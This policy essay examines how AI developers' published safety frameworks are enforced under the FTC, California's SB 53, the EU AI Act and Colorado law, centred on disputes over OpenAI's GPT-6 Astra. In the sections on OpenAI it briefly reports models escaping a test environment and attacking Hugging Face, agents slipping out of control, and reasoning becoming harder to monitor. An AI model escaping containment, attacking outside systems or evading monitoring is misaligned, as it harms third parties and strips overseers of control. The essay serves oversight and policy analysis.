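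Everalbum paid no fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates the settlement. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. A company may therefore lose little the first time it breaks a promise, unless it has to delete something valuable.

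Most of the FTC's AI cases up to 2025 were about exaggerated claims for AI products. DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000. Workado had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, but the FTC said it was 53% accurate in tests on general text. The FTC could use the same law against a company that secretly broke its own published ban on using AI, but these cases don't show how willing it would be.

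American states have similar laws. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged deception. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by disputing OpenAI's page on parental controls for ChatGPT.

Deception law works best against specific promises to customers. A regulator could test Aerie's promise not to use AI-generated people in its content, but would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to use AI "responsibly". The FTC also has no authority over police forces. A lawsuit settlement instead imposed an enforceable limit on Detroit's police.

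Experience with privacy policies suggests that the threat of enforcement isn't enough by itself to make companies do what they publish. Studies keep finding mismatches between apps' privacy policies and the data the apps send, although the FTC has been bringing privacy cases for more than 25 years. The FTC can investigate only a tiny fraction of the apps on sale, so any one app is unlikely to be punished.

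### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that involve safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. A newspaper or police force that only uses such a model has no duties under it.

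California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets danger thresholds, what precautions it takes at each one and how it uses outside assessors. The law doesn't set the thresholds or the precautions, so a developer that chose a very high threshold and weak precautions could still comply.

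When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer sends summaries of the risks from models it uses internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

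A developer can change its framework at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If this rule had applied in 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI would probably have had to explain the weaker wording that they did not point out to readers. But a developer could still loosen a limit, release a model the next day and explain the change nearly a month later.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The same penalty applies to false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

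Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. Among other changes, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The bill might not have passed without these changes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills up to June 2026, found that the most ambitious bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

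The penalty is small for the largest companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $385 million a week. If following its framework delayed a release and cost it 1% of one week's revenue, it would lose about $3.9 million, more than the maximum penalty for three violations. However, the law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the attorney general could argue that one release involved several. An investigation could also do more damage than the fine by exposing internal documents or worrying customers.

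### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

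OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test for this. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and found no ambiguity. If a company can clarify a rule in the report it releases with a model, it has almost as much freedom as if it could rewrite the rule.

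In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under California law. It covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. OpenAI rates how dangerous a model is using tiers from one to three.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI assigned no tiers to any of them in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026.

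OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. OpenAI (2026) had said the same in May, before the allegation, when it published the new framework. But OpenAI had also named the new framework as the one that California's law applies to, so following the older one doesn't excuse it from keeping a promise made only in the new one.

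The allegation about missing tiers has weaknesses. OpenAI defined tiers for only three of the four risks and called its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It promised to publish "details of these assessments" when it launched a model, but did not specifically promise to publish the tier. It could argue that it had assigned the tiers privately and published enough detail. Manipulation is also not one of the catastrophic risks that SB 53 lists, so omitting it may not break California law.

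The allegation about loss of control is stronger. OpenAI says in the new framework that it currently estimates how likely and how severe this harm would be. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk. If OpenAI made the estimate, SB 53 required it to publish a summary when it released the model. If it made no estimate, it departed from its own framework.

OpenAI might answer that its system cards covered loss of control under other headings. In Astra's card, it reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The ability to evade such monitoring is part of OpenAI's definition of Tier 2 for loss of control. But without a tier rating, readers can't tell whether OpenAI thought Astra had reached Tier 2.

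### What the state has done

In February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the first allegation. A more serious incident followed in July, when experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The state then opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Between those two steps, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

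California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The state cites its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, on the first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state has yet to prove its case. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure, closely watched environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

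California is therefore using a version of the deception argument against a developer that SB 53 also covers. The unfair competition law also applies to business practices that break other laws, so breaches of SB 53 could still become part of the case. Its penalties are up to $2,500 per violation, but a court may count many violations. If it counted each misled customer separately, the penalties for 400 customers could reach $1 million, which is SB 53's maximum for one violation.

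The state may have turned to older laws partly because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. An attack by an escaped model counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Under the older laws, the state can sue over a misleading reassurance without proving any of these.

The suit may also test one of the more specific statements in OpenAI's new framework, that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default". This means that OpenAI normally runs its models in a closed environment with limited access to outside networks. The words "by default" allow exceptions, but investigators with access to OpenAI's records could check whether the statement was true in July.

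### The EU's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. Martino Lena explains that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The power to run evaluations gives the EU a form of outside verification, which California removed from its bill.

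EU fines can also be much larger than California's. Under the Act, the Commission can fine such a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

Many developers plan to show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which leaves many of the important judgements to them. For example, when OpenAI tested Astra's dangerous abilities, it counted a refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. A model that completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50 would score 80% by this method, but 30% if refusals counted as failures. If the danger threshold were 50%, the developer would have to add safeguards under the first method but not the second.

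OpenAI chose the more cautious method here, but nothing forces other developers to do the same. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, and require them to explain each choice. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether those powers make developers keep their promises.

### Laws that cover deployers

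These laws don't cover most organisations that merely use AI. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, which applied to organisations that give AI a large part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It required them to state on their websites which kinds of AI system they use and how they manage the risk of discrimination. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it, and a breach would count as a deceptive trade practice.

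Legislators postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026, and by 1 May both xAI and the US Justice Department were challenging it in court, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). Even if it took effect on 30 June, it would have been in force for only about five months by early December, which is too short to show whether deployers publish accurate statements.

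Colorado's law was written to make deployers disclose the AI they use, but not to make them promise to use less. Compulsory disclosure could still make a voluntary limit easier to check. If a company used AI to choose job applicants after promising never to do so, it would have to either disclose its hiring software and admit that it had broken its promise, or omit the software and make a false legal statement.

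Some disclosure laws, such as California's AB 2013, have no penalty of their own. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. LawAI, a legal research group, expects the state to enforce it through California's unfair competition law, and notes that xAI is challenging AB 2013 as an unconstitutional seizure of trade secrets.

### Does liability make companies promise less?

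If a company can be sued for breaking a promise, its lawyers have a reason to make the promise vague. Brittney Gallagher accuses Anthropic of doing this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project. She says Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, instead of using its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with the law. According to Gallagher, the new document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding precautions to them. She argues that it requires so little that an auditor would probably find Anthropic had followed it.

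The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so its reading of Anthropic's documents may be unsympathetic. But OpenAI's two frameworks show a similar difference.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon | High | Tier 2 |
| Precautions at that level | Security controls and safeguards against misuse | "Appropriate" measures, with no list for each tier |
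| Precautions at the top level | Halt development | Do not release the model unless further measures make the risk acceptable |
| Loss of control | Not assessed, according to the Midas Project | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |

OpenAI kept much the same danger levels in the document it wrote for regulators, but removed the fixed consequences for reaching them. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for hacking under the Preparedness Framework and released it anyway. The April 2025 wording would have required a halt at that rating, so OpenAI must have changed the rule, decided that its safeguards met it, or broken it. The newer framework only requires OpenAI to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable.

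This comparison is limited because OpenAI wrote the newer framework for the EU as well as California, so SB 53 may not be the reason for its wording. OpenAI also kept the Preparedness Framework, and a false statement about following either document could still be illegal. In one respect OpenAI promises more in the newer framework, because it covers loss of control.

Frameworks were also vague before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues gave most of them low scores in December 2025, and xAI had already weakened its promise to notify the police. Companies might have been preparing for new laws, but they had other reasons to avoid firm promises. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Gallagher, who quotes him, reports that he didn't think Anthropic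 had given in.

Researchers could test the objection by scoring the same frameworks again. If the frameworks of developers covered by SB 53 had become vaguer while those of smaller developers had not, liability would be a more likely cause. The comparison would still be difficult, because the largest developers also face the most competition and EU rules.

California can still discourage vague frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that the state has yet to settle how detailed a framework must be. They describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government the power to check them. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policies, and a vague framework provides little. Because the penalty applies to any company that fails to publish a "compliant" framework, the attorney general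 could argue that a document with no real thresholds doesn't qualify.

Defenders of modest promises can reply that a bold promise does little good if the company drops it when it matters. Gallagher describes how xAI pledged in August 2025 not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a model that scored 71.9%, and xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. People who trusted the pledge were worse off than if xAI had promised only to publish each model's score and kept that promise.

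Whether a modest pledge is better than a bold one depends on how likely the company is to keep each. Suppose a pledge to halt development would do ten units of good if the company kept it, and a pledge to publish test results would do two. With a 10% chance of keeping the first and a 90% chance of keeping the second, the modest pledge would do more good on average, at 1.8 units against 1. If the chance of a halt rises to 30%, the bold pledge would do more, at 3 units. The bold pledge looks worse if regulators or customers believe it and become less vigilant, as people living near chemical plants may have done under Responsible Care.

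Legislators could avoid part of this trade-off by setting a minimum that every framework must contain. Gallagher suggests copying financial accounting, where an expert body writes the standards and a government agency oversees it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define best practices. The law could still set a simpler minimum, such as requiring developers to state the risk tier of each new model. That would have settled much of the dispute over GPT-6 Astra.
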